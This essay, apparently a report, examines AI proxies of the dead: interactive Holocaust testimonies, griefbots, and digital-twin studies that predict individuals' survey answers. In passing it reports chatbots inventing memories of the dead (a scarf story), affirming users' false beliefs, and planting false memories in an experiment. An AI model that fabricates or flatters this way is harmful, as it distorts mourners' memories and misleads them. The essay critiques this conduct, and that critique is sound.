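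Emulation would not have fully preserved Gutter's prototype. An emulator could imitate the Apple computer that ran the program, but the program sent visitors' speech to Google's servers, and no museum can preserve Google's 2015 speech recognizer. The developers had an alternative that archivists could have preserved because it ran on the machine itself, but it got about 19% of words wrong, compared with 5% for Google's.

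Staff at the USC Shoah Foundation keep updating the selection of clips by reviewing logs of visitors' questions and linking a question to a better clip when they find one. They promise interviewees and their families that they will not edit, alter or censor any response. Keeping the recordings fixed while improving the selection is sensible, but it gives the staff more influence than the promise suggests. If they never linked a clip to any question, visitors would almost never see it, even though the file would be intact.

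### How the message changes while the files stay the same

The choice of clips already shaped the portrait of Gutter in the first trials. The operators used only 551 of the 1,251 available clips, and the 25 most popular accounted for 24% of everything they played. When the developers later looked for suitable replies to the 400 test questions, they found an average of 4.6 clips per question. Gutter had often discussed the same subject several times, perhaps in different moods, so the ranking determines which version a visitor hears. A new classifier could make him seem more forgiving or more bitter even if the recordings stayed the same.

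The meaning of a recorded answer can also change with time. When a museum visitor asked Gutter how old he was, the program played a clip in which he gives his year of birth and adds that "we are now in two thousand and fourteen". That answer will stay clear because it includes the date, but others will become misleading. Four people in the trials asked "Where do you live now?" in exactly those words, so Gutter recorded an answer, and the "now" in it remains 2014. Artstein and colleagues accept this, and call the interaction "archival" because future audiences will have to understand such answers as belonging to a particular time. Audiences may find that difficult when a life-sized person appears to be listening to them. CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026) reported that Elster's recording was still answering questions at a museum in Illinois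 eight years after he died.

Vocabulary also shifts. Gamber notes that people called those who had lived through the camps "displaced persons" in 1945, and that "survivor" came into use only after Adolf Eichmann's trial in the 1960s. A program that searches Boder's interviews for matching words could miss relevant passages because visitors now use a word that his interviewees did not.

Digitizing a document can remove part of its meaning before anyone queries the archive. Yogev Yisraeli (2026), in *The Challenge of Holocaust Memory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Tel Aviv University study that found that digital tools help people read Holocaust documents but can obscure what the writing material, the damage and how the documents survived convey. Fredbot has the same limitation, since a transcribed love letter doesn't show the handwriting.

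Later audiences will also want to know different things. The developers planned mainly for people to ask Gutter about the Holocaust, but many people in the trials asked about his present life, his work and his children. Two weeks after the trials ended, two people at a demonstration independently asked where in Poland Łódź is, which nobody had asked before. The developers can film more answers while an interviewee is alive, but after the interviewee dies, any new questions that the recordings don't cover will stay unanswered.

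### The case for quoting and its limits

Masha Pearl runs The Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors that helped develop an interactive recording of the survivor Sonia Warshawski. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is preserving Holocaust survivor stories. But should it be trusted?* (2026), she argues that survivors' choices about what to tell and what to withhold are part of their testimony. If Warshawski never said something, the system pauses, and Pearl considers that silence "the whole point". Quoting also lets anyone who doubts an answer trace it to a recording. A generated sentence may draw on real recordings, but no recording shows the person saying it, because they never did.

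This argument is strong for the recorded words but weaker for the answer, because its meaning also depends on the question. Some of Gutter's clips last less than a second and contain only "yes" or "no". If a visitor asked whether he had forgiven the guards and the program played a "yes" he had given to a different question, the clip would pass every fixity check but mislead the visitor about what Gutter thought. Museums could greatly reduce this risk by showing each clip's date and the interviewer's original question. This should be easy for Gutter's clips, because the developers used the interviewers' questions to train the classifier.

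The more serious objection applies when people want advice. The quoting version of Wilma's proxy has one passage about living at home and one about private memories. If a trustee asks about "a device that would let Anton stay at home", it will probably play the first, which sounds like approval, but if the trustee asks about "a device that records Anton's memories", it will probably play the second, which sounds like a refusal. Her advice would seem to change with the trustee's wording. A strict threshold could prevent this by returning nothing, but then the trustees would have no help. They would do better to hear both passages and decide for themselves.

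### Whether to add generated answers

Molloy (2026), in *How AI is changing the face of grief*, similarly divides services for the bereaved into archival ones, which organize a person's stored material, and generative ones, which compose new statements. The researchers Jenny Kidd and Eva Nieto McAvoy told Molloy that generative bots are much more ethically fraught because their replies are not grounded in the person's actual thoughts or values. They also have concerns about archival services, since both kinds turn grief into data for a business.

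Museums with survivor recordings have good reason to answer visitors only in the survivors' recorded words, and some advertise that they do. The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York offers conversations with recordings of ten survivors, and Mann Publications stresses that the exhibit does not use generative AI. According to its annual report, *30 Years of Building Legacies for the Future* (2025), the USC Shoah Foundation uses AI, but to build the keyword indexes that help people find testimonies.

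Germany's Social Democratic Party went further and used AI to give a voice to a woman whom the Nazis had persecuted, and other institutions plan similar avatars. *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* (Ginsburg, 2026) condemned the practice as a sacrilege. Ailias AI, a company that makes AI versions of historical figures, is more permissive, but it wants each figure to have a named steward, continuing review by curators and openness about interpretive choices, according to *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch* (Hardaker, 2026). The company would benefit if museums accepted such figures, but its conditions show how much work they would involve. Curators cannot check everything a generative system might say before an exhibition opens, as they can with recorded clips.

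A language model might be more useful for understanding the question than for writing the answer. *How to Make Museums More Interactive?* (2025) examined 727 questions that visitors asked a generative museum chatbot in one month. Nearly a third were incomplete or cut off, mostly because the system mistook a pause for the end of the question, but they could usually be corrected by changing only a few characters. A model could make these corrections, or rephrase a question as the museum guides do, and the archive could then reply with a recording.

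Archivists have not settled on common rules. At a symposium in Paris in June 2026, they discussed a draft recommendation on the use of digital testimonies. The program in American University of Paris' *Principles for Ethical Use of Digital Testimonies of Victims and Witnesses* (2026) shows that the draft's definitions and objectives were still open. Whatever archivists decide about new recordings, the USC Shoah Foundation promised to leave the responses in existing ones unaltered. Most of the people who recorded them have since died and can't agree to different terms.

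## Griefbots that say new things in a dead person's name

Unlike an archive of recordings, a griefbot can nearly always answer a question that nobody asked while the person was alive, because a language model writes the reply. Part of the reply may come from the dead person's messages and part from what the mourner has told the bot. The rest comes from strangers' writing in the model's training data.

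Few griefbot developers seem to have decided whether a dead person's values should stay fixed or change. Their choices about what data to collect and whose feedback to use largely determined this instead. Mourners keep contributing after the dead person no longer can, so a griefbot's values can change for years without anyone trying to estimate how the dead person's own values would have changed.

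### Whose data, and whose control

Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian entrepreneur, died in November 2015 after a car hit him in Moscow. Three months after his death, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran the chatbot start-up Luka, was texting a chatbot version of him. Sisto recounts in *Chatting With the Dead* that she first reread thousands of messages they had exchanged since 2008. She left out those that felt too personal, and her developers fed the rest to a neural network along with more than 30 million lines of Russian text. Mazurenko had not agreed to any of this, though his last project had been about "disrupting death", according to Cool Hunting's *Symposium Stockholm 2016*.

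One person who tried the Mazurenko bot was struck that its phrases were "really his" (Longreads, 2016), but Mazurenko had written them for other occasions. In an exchange reprinted in Futility Closet's *Next Best Thing* (2019), Kuyda asks how he is, and the bot replies that it is a little down and hopes she isn't doing anything interesting without it. The reply reads as loneliness because it comes from a dead man, though a living friend might text the same thing on a dull evening.

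Mazurenko's mother used the bot to find out what her son had thought about various subjects. She probably learned some true things, since the bot drew on messages he had sent to other people. But if the network filled a gap with ordinary Russian that wasn't based on his messages, the reply would have looked the same to her.

LivesOn, a service that a London advertising agency announced in 2013 with Queen Mary, University of London, would have started while the user was still alive. The program would learn her tastes and syntax from her tweets and post its own tweets to a separate feed. According to ABC News' *_LivesOn* (2013), she could log in and correct it, and her followers could also help train it by marking the tweets they liked. Salon (2013) reported that after her death an executor would decide whether the account stayed active.

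This is a tracking policy that loses its best source of correction when the person dies. If followers' favorites still counted after that, they would be the only feedback left, and people favorite tweets they enjoy, whether or not the dead person would have written them. A mild person's account could become steadily funnier or angrier. LivesOn is now defunct. When the International Business Times covered it, the service was taking early sign-ups but had no launch date.

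Meta has patented a system that could act for a user who was on a long break or dead. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, filed the patent in November 2023, and the US patent office granted it on December 30, 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta patents AI that could keep you posting from beyond the grave* (2026). The system would retrain an existing language model on one user's posts, comments, chats, voice messages and likes, and could also use purchases and other activity outside Meta's platforms. It would then react to other people's posts, answer private messages and simulate calls.

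The user would decide what the model could learn from. Lerner David's *AI to Die for* gives the example of someone who allows messages to friends but not to family. A bot trained under this seemingly sensible privacy setting might answer a man's widow the way he used to write to his friends.

Suppose his niece posts about a candidate who entered politics ten years after he died. A "like" from his account would be a political judgment in his name, and the model would have to infer it from his old activity. If the inference were good, this would amount to a fixed-values policy. But Fortune (2026) points out that the technology would drive engagement on Meta's platforms, and if Meta adjusted the bot for that purpose, that would be another source of drift. According to MWN Lifestyle, Meta has said it has "no plans to move forward with this example".

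HereAfter AI is closer to the archives. People tell their life story to a chatbot or a human biographer before they die, and Manning and colleagues note that relatives can then ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. To the extent that the answers are recordings, the product is a quoting proxy, and the representee controls the content by choosing what to record. However, the essay *On Grief and Griefbots* describes the product as a "lifelike replica" that the company compiles from these conversations and other data. A relative who asks it for advice would need to know whether the answer is a recording or comes from such a replica.

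Project December leaves much more to the mourner. People have used it to talk to a model trained on a dead partner's or relative's texts, so the survivor decides which texts represent the person. Others use a general-purpose chatbot instead of a specialist company's product. Of the 26 griefbot users in China whom Li and Lan interviewed, 17 had used ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, Doubao, either alone or with another app. Much of such a bot's information about the dead person comes from what the mourner types in. One woman wrote out a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had fallen in love, and a man supplied his friend's pet phrases. Another woman left out anything about her grandmother that might shame the family.

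### What mourners accept as true to the person

The bots in Manning and colleagues' study had even less information to work from. The 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, each filled in a short questionnaire about a dead relative or friend, covering personality and manner of speaking. They then chatted for about 20 minutes with each of two versions of the bot, in random order. One spoke as the dead person, and the other described the person from outside, like a family archivist. A researcher relayed messages between participants and GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive.

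Most participants felt closer to the first-person version. But many ignored the difference, and several began calling the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One man told it he didn't know whether he was on the right path and asked what his grandfather would tell him. It described what his grandfather would have said, and the man answered, "That sounds like him."

GPT-4 had only the grandson's short description of his grandfather to work from, so the advice was a guess at what a man of that description would say. The grandson recognized his own description in it. Another participant was moved by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. It most likely came from GPT-4 itself, which could have generated the same question for almost anyone.

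Resemblance could also be accidental. One woman found the archivist more like her grandmother than the first-person version was, because her grandmother used to talk at people without letting them answer. The researchers hadn't known this and had only told the model to describe the grandmother in the third person.

The participants mainly judged whether a reply felt right, so their approval is weak evidence about a bot's values. The study also can't show what would happen over a longer period, because each participant had only one session and a researcher was ready to fix bad replies.

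Li and Lan's interviewees had used their bots for between one month and two years, so their accounts come closer to showing change. But in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they described how their own memories of the dead had changed, and someone whose memory has changed may not know what it was like before. Li and Lan also recruited on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning and required at least a month of use, so their sample excludes people who tried a griefbot once and disliked it.

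### How a mourner changes the bot

A griefbot can change even if its developer never changes the language model. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, explains how the "memory" feature that spread among commercial chatbots in 2025 makes this possible. The application selects summaries of earlier conversations and gives them to the model with the user's new message, so the same model receives different text.

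Suppose a woman tells a bot that imitates her dead father that he was never so harsh with her. The application stores a note that her father was gentle. The next time she asks for advice, the model receives the note and writes a gentler reply. She thanks it warmly, and the application may note that too. After a year, notes about his gentleness could outnumber the stern letters she uploaded at the start.

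Mourners also leave some errors uncorrected. One man in Li and Lan's study attributed memory lapses in the bot of his uncle to the uncle's age, saying it was "normal for him to forget things". The chatbot is unlikely to correct the mourner either. According to ScienceBlog, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that generative AI can affirm a user's false beliefs and build on them. If a son is sure that his father would have approved of selling the house, the bot will probably agree, and the next conversation can start from that assumption.

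A griefbot's new statements can comfort people. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She talked to her grandmother's bot about it and felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Her relief doesn't depend on whether her real grandmother would have forgiven her. But if the bot stores the conversation, the forgiveness becomes part of how it imitates her grandmother.

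A mourner may not notice the bot drifting away from the dead person because her memory of him may drift with it. In an invented example, a father's strictness was 8 on a ten-point scale. His daughter remembers him accurately but wishes he had been a 4. The bot starts at 8, and each month her corrections move it a tenth of the remaining distance to 4. Her memory of him then moves a tenth of the way toward the bot.

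| | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's actual strictness | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bot | 8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Daughter's memory | 8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Gap between bot and memory | 0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

After one year she might feel that something is off. After three years the bot seems almost right to her, although it and her memory are both nearly four points away from her father. The rates are arbitrary, but with any steady rates the bot and her memory eventually match each other and what she wished for. A brother who never used the bot would still remember an 8, and a diary would still record one.

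### Mnemonic distortion

The example assumes that a bot can change a mourner's memory. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 article, which SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes at length. It happens when a bot's misrepresentations become part of how people remember the dead, and in the worst case the bot's version replaces the memory.

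Ward's argument starts from the similarity between a griefbot's true and false replies. One sentence may repeat something a mother wrote, the next may extend her views to a new subject, and a third may be invented, but they all appear in the same window and in the same voice. Ward calls this "boundary conflation" and compares it to reading a supposedly factual biography of an author one knows well. The familiar parts are correct, so the reader trusts the unfamiliar parts, and nothing on the page marks the invented ones.

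Griefbot users are also poorly equipped to notice when the bot makes something up. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, and they see a source that responds to them as more capable than a static one. Grief can impair users' thinking as well.

Some users say they want only to feel close to the person and aren't looking for information. Ward thinks this doesn't protect them, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, whatever their reason for asking. A photograph of him wouldn't create such a belief. This part of the argument bears most directly on values, because the dead person never gave any opinions about later events.

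Ward accepts the objection that living memory also reshapes the dead, as when people imagine what their mother would have said or absorb a sister's version of a family quarrel. But Ward replies that the bot's distortions reach the user in a form the user did not create and cannot easily check.

The reply doesn't cover every case. The woman in Li and Lan's study who expected to forget her father's sternness was herself distorting her memory of him, as people did with photo albums long before chatbots. The bot may have made this easier by giving her a milder father to talk to, but this differs from ordinary idealization only in degree.

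Ward's reply fits another of Li and Lan's interviewees much better. She showed her grandmother's bot an old photo, and it told a story about a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up. Li and Lan write more generally that new and old memories blur together, but she is the only person they quote as unsure whether something happened, and they don't report how many others were unsure.

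She had one way to check the story, because the bot had only the information about her grandmother that she had given it. She neither remembered the story nor had told it to the bot, so it could have come from her grandmother only if the scarf came up in the recordings she used to copy her grandmother's voice. The model almost certainly invented it, perhaps because there was a scarf in the photo. Mazurenko's mother could not have ruled out a new story this way, because her son's bot contained real messages she had never read. Those messages gave her better grounds for believing a reply that told her something new, but they also made false replies harder for her to spot.

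A sister who tells the scarf story may have been there, and a cousin can contradict her. A bot was never there, but it will probably supply more details about that day if someone asks. Still, a bot could be easier to check than a sister in one way, because its developer can store every conversation and mark which sentences are based on a letter and which are the model's own. Ward says that the risk depends on design, and such marking seems the most direct remedy. It might not be enough, given how many of Manning and colleagues' participants spoke to a bot that called itself an archivist as if it were their grandmother.

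Experiments on other kinds of memory support the idea that a chatbot can change how mourners remember the dead person. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an American experiment in which a chatbot introduced small errors into conversations. Participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno showed people a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian, and the viewers' memories shifted to match AI-written summaries that got a detail wrong. Such errors may be common. When the researchers asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries, 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the collision, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

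It's less clear how far this applies to memories of the dead. People have little to remember from a 25-second clip, whereas a daughter can check a false story about her father against decades of experience with him. But she has also forgotten most of those decades, so many invented events could still seem plausible to her. A good test would record what people remember about the dead person before they first use a griefbot and ask them again years later. Neither of the two 2026 user studies did this.

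Families could make their own record to check a griefbot against. Before anyone talks to the bot, each relative would write down how the dead person felt about money, religion or privacy. Without such notes, the relatives who are supposed to notice the bot's errors may gradually come to believe them.

### Whether a griefbot should age

A 2025 advertisement for the avatar app 2wai shows a dead woman's avatar talking to her grandson when he is a baby, a schoolboy and a man about to become a father. The avatar looks the same age throughout but responds to each new event in his life. Many griefbots probably also combine a dead person's past personality with new information.

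One worry about such a bot is that it keeps mourners from adjusting to the death. *On Grief and Griefbots* draws on the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor, who sees grief as a kind of learning. Mourners have long expected the person to be around, and they need time to reconcile that expectation with their memory of the death. A bot that answers every evening may prolong that expectation.

This is a reason for caution about griefbots, but it doesn't favor updating them. A simulated mother who knows about the latest election and has changed her mind about the prime minister seems more alive than one who repeats her opinions from 2026. If the danger is that mourners will go on expecting the person to be there, updating the bot could make it worse.

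The worry specific to frozen values is their influence on the living. The political scientist Carl Öhman argues that through AI, the past itself gains agency and extends into the present. If so, making a griefbot more accurate doesn't resolve the worry. A perfectly accurate copy of a grandfather who thought women should not work could press that view on granddaughters born after his death, and it might be more persuasive than his letters because it could answer their objections.

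Some people worry that evolving bots will turn into someone else. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, argue that a relationship with a griefbot cannot truly continue the relationship with the dead person, though it might support the mourner's continuing bond with them. But one of Li and Lan's interviewees sent his grandfather's bot new photos of his village and told it about his life, and this seemed to him "a continuation of the relationship, as if the deceased were still alive".

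How a griefbot changes depends heavily on who talks to it. If two cousins each had a copy of their grandfather and confided in it for ten years, the copies would probably become different from each other. The real grandfather would also have changed, but as one person, and partly because of his own friends, illnesses and reading. Families may also disagree about a bot they share. Manning and colleagues point out that relatives can have competing memories of the dead person, and that a bot that comforts one relative may seem to another to violate the dead person's dignity.

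Static and evolving ghosts are less distinct in practice than in Morris and Brubaker's scheme. A bot that its developer calls static will still evolve if it uses the mourner's conversations as evidence about the dead person. To freeze the bot, a developer would have to store what the mourner tells it, such as news of a grandson's wedding, separately from the description of the dead grandmother, which would draw only on what she left behind. Even then, the conversations might affect how the bot portrays her, since a model that reads a hundred affectionate conversations before each reply is likely to write affectionately.

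### Limited bots and expiry dates

A third position is that a griefbot should do less. *On Grief and Griefbots* sees some value in an occasional, brief chat, provided that the mourner keeps a sense of separation and the bot keeps reminding her that it lacks intention and consciousness. Its example is a bot that uses a father's voice to remind his child how good it felt to be protected. The bot can do this without giving opinions about anything that happened after he died. If a developer had it decline requests for such opinions, the choice between freezing and updating his values would hardly arise, and the bot would invent views for him less often.

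A developer can also limit how long the bot runs. Project December originally gave each bot a finite supply of prepaid credits, and the bot ended when they ran out. LivesOn would have let an executor decide how long the bot ran. The company You, Only Virtual instead promises that people will "Never Have to Say Goodbye" to those they love. Participants in Manning and colleagues' study most feared contact that never ended, though they worried more about other people becoming dependent than about becoming dependent themselves.

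An expiry date protects better against a bot's values becoming outdated than against a mourner changing them. Few adults' values change much in a year, so a bot that runs only that long hardly needs to update them. But a mourner can change the bot's values much faster. In the invented example, the bot lost almost three of its eight points of strictness in the first year. To limit that drift, the developer would have to make the bot's life very short, or also keep the daughter's corrections out of her father's profile.

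Ending a bot can also hurt the person who uses it. One woman in Manning and colleagues' study felt that her grandmother had kept a promise to visit her after death, and asked her grandmother to come again. If a company shut down the bot, someone like her could feel it as a second loss. An end date she chose at the start might be easier to accept, although people in the first weeks of grief may not know what they will want later.

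A gentler way to retire a griefbot would be to switch off the language model and leave the family with the letters, messages and recordings. They would keep everything the dead person contributed and lose the part that could keep changing. They would have to decide separately whether to keep the old conversations with the griefbot, which a mourner may treasure but which contain the invented memories.

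None of this suits a proxy that someone needs because a long time has passed. Wilma died in 2041, and her trustees want her advice about Anton's implant in 2056. If her proxy had expired after a year, it would have avoided fourteen years of possible drift, but it would have been gone seven years before the implant existed.

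## Tests of how well a model can predict one person's answers

Wilma's trustees need a proxy that can predict what she would have said about things she never discussed. Nobody can check its answers once she is dead, but researchers can test the same ability on living people. They hide some of a person's answers from a language model, have it predict those answers from other things the person has said, and compare the predictions with the real answers. They call these systems digital twins, agents or simulations.

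On standard survey questions, the best of these systems now come fairly close to matching a person's answers as consistently as the person does when asked again. They have done much worse on unfamiliar questions, which a proxy will face more often as its record of the person ages.

### A thousand interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. It asked for their life stories and views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

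The original agents ran on GPT-4o. The model received the transcript, along with notes on the participant that it had written earlier in the role of a psychologist, economist, political scientist or demographer. For each survey question, it described the kind of person who would choose each option, then predicted the participant's choice.

People don't always repeat their own answers, even after two weeks, so the researchers compared each agent with the participant's own consistency:

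normalized accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the agent matched) / (share that the person repeated two weeks later)

The 2024 version reported a normalized accuracy of 85% for agents built from interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that agents with only demographic information reached about 70%.

A November 2026 revision rebuilt the agents with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave some of them the participant's other survey answers as well as the interview. When asked the same 150 questions again, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. The best agents matched 72.8% of participants' answers, so their normalized accuracy is 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%.

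That score is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about a participant and always picked the sample's most common answer would score 75%. A more informative measure is how far an agent gets from this baseline toward the person's own consistency. For the best agents, this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Progress from baseline to retest |
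|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose Wilma has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in five. She would give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a proxy that always gave her settled opinion would match 80% of her answers. Its normalized accuracy would be 118% (80% ÷ 68%).

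A model can also score high without being able to tell people apart. One survey question was whether people would approve of a police officer hitting someone who had sworn at the officer. The GPT-4o agents matched 94% of the answers, for a normalized accuracy of 100%, but the correlation between their answers and the participants' was −0.01. Nearly everyone gave the same answer, and the agents' predictions didn't help identify the few who answered differently.

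The best agents in the revision matched 81% of participants' answers about facts and behavior but only 69% of their answers about social and moral attitudes. On the attitude questions, the agents' Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40, compared with 0.62 when participants answered the questions a second time.

Personal data did not help predict decisions about money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best agents' choices in the economic games were off by 0.29 on average, about the same as always guessing the average choice (0.28). The agents tended to choose what would earn the most, which people often don't. This result is a reason for caution about a proxy that manages a family fund, although a game with a bonus of at most $10 is not much like managing one.

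### Questions outside the record

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) criticized the 2024 study because its data were not public and outsiders could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues addressed the overlap by screening 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and dropping 27 survey questions that were too similar. The interview transcripts remain private, and three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior.

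Peng and colleagues used a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and Gui, 2025), for which 2,058 American adults answered 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other characteristics. This took each person nearly two and a half hours on average, over four waves. Twins made from the answers were 72% accurate on questions hidden from them, or 88% after normalization, but that first test did not compare them with twins made only from demographics.

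In the later study, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, acting as each participant's twin and using all of that person's earlier answers.

The researchers measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the participant's. If a participant chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one sixth of the scale and its accuracy was 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants', which shows how well the twins' answers reflected differences between participants.

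| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation in the second row isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Hundreds of extra answers from each person improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which was not statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, but it was still weak at 0.197, meaning that the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

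Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. The twins with the full record are in the right order, but every answer is still off by one. Similarly, Wilma's proxy might correctly treat her as more private than her sister and still give privacy the wrong weight.

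The twins' answers were closer to the answers the same model gave without personal information than to the real participants' answers. They also showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the participants' answers did, and they rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A proxy of Wilma with the same leaning on privacy would put too little weight on keeping Anton's memories private, and nobody could tell from its answers that the leaning came from the model.

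Digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The study tested group averages, but its results give families in those groups another reason to test a proxy before they rely on it.

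Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at its least random setting gave the best correlation, 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The participants' earlier answers probably contained little more that would help predict these outcomes.

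Park and colleagues' 2026 results look much better. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between their best agents' answers and the participants' was 0.64, compared with 0.76 when the participants were retested. These agents' answers also matched the person's more often (73%) than they matched those of a simulation given no information about the person (64%), the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found.

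The newer model may explain part of this, but the difference in questions probably explains more. Someone who has talked for two hours about her life, faith and politics has given a good basis for guessing her opinion on abortion. Park and colleagues estimate that interviewees had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and had given grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Many of the questions in the 19 new studies were about particular articles, jobs or products that did not appear in the records. A question about a memory implant invented after Wilma's death is more like those.

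### From two weeks to thirty years

Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks, and *Identity from the Outside* stresses that the study did not follow people over time. Peng and colleagues asked their participants new questions and did not test whether a twin's accuracy declines over the years. In none of these studies did researchers give a model someone's old answers and score it on what the same person said decades later.

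A high score today doesn't mean that the person's answers will last. Park and colleagues sorted survey questions by how much people's real opinions had changed over two years in an earlier panel. The best agents had a normalized accuracy of 92% on the least stable third of the questions and 91% on the most stable third.

A rough calculation shows how a proxy's errors at the cutoff date might combine with later change in the person's values. If the two are unrelated, the proxy's correlation with the person's later values is its correlation at the cutoff multiplied by the stability of those values. In the Dutch panel, the more pessimistic estimate of stability over 36 years was 0.57, so a perfect copy of the person at the cutoff would have a correlation of 0.57 with their values 36 years later. Park and colleagues' agents start at 0.74 after correction for noise and would fall to about 0.42,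 while Peng and colleagues' twins start at 0.20 and would fall to about 0.11.

On unfamiliar questions, a proxy could therefore match the person less closely on its first day than a perfect copy would after 36 years. The comparison is crude, partly because Peng and colleagues' figure is not corrected for noise and would be somewhat higher if it were. Still, for a proxy like Wilma's, the choice between frozen and updated values may matter less than how well its developers knew her values at the start.

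Researchers could replace this guesswork with a backtest, in which a model predicts answers that people have already given. The two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years would suit it, because they asked the same people about their values again and again. It could work as follows:

1. Give the model each person's answers from the first few waves and hide the rest.
2. Have a fixed-values proxy and an extrapolating proxy predict the person's answers 5, 10 and 20 years later.
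3. Make the same predictions with simple methods, such as repeating the person's old answer, moving it toward the average, or using only demographics.
4. Compare every prediction with the real answer, allowing for how inconsistently people answer the question at any age.

An extrapolating proxy would have to predict a person's answers better than a one-line formula that moves their old answer toward the average. Otherwise, its account of how the person matured would not improve on the formula.

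Today's models have been trained on text about what happened next. A model trained on text from 2026 has information that nobody had in 1996, such as the news that same-sex marriage became widely accepted. The test is fair if the proxy would get new models as it ages, since a model from 2056 will also have been trained on text about how living people changed their minds. If the proxy would keep its original model, researchers would need one trained only on text from before the hidden answers. They would also have to watch for published results in the training data. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong tendency to accept a preselected option in a famous experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same tendency.

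The backtest would also suit the extrapolating policy better than the fixed-values policy. People's later answers show what they came to think, not what they would have said at the cutoff if they had known the later facts. The backtest could measure how much predictive accuracy is lost by freezing values, but a fixed-values proxy that failed to predict a real change in someone's values would have worked as its developers intended.

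Ratings of participants' values by people who know them could serve as a second measure. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that these ratings were as stable over three years as people's ratings of themselves. Stable ratings can still be wrong. For example, a daughter may misjudge her father in the same way for years.

### Long conversations and repeated summaries

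The 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues showed that a proxy that is accurate at first can still drift within a single conversation. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites later work suggesting that larger models may hold an assigned identity less steadily than smaller ones. It also cites a method that reduced inconsistency by more than 55% but requires costly training for each persona.

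Memory can cause drift too. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the application usually replaces the older parts with a summary. In an invented example, Wilma says that she doesn't want strangers reading her diary but wouldn't mind a nurse doing so. The application summarizes this as "Wilma doesn't want others to read her diary," and later summarizes that as "Wilma opposes sharing personal data." Each step looks reasonable, but a proxy that relied on the last version might refuse Anton any implant that let a nurse see his recordings.

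Carefully summarizing an interview once loses little predictive accuracy. When Park and colleagues replaced the interview transcripts with bullet points, the agents matched 68.7% of the answers, down from 69.4%, and kept 91% of their lead over agents given only demographics. But if each new summary were written from the previous one and kept 91% of the remaining lead, 39% of the original lead would be left after ten rounds. Real losses might be smaller, because later summaries could mostly copy earlier ones. It is safer to keep the transcript and write every new summary from it. Lin and colleagues' system links its summaries to the original conversations and periodically checks them for errors.

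### When the underlying model changes

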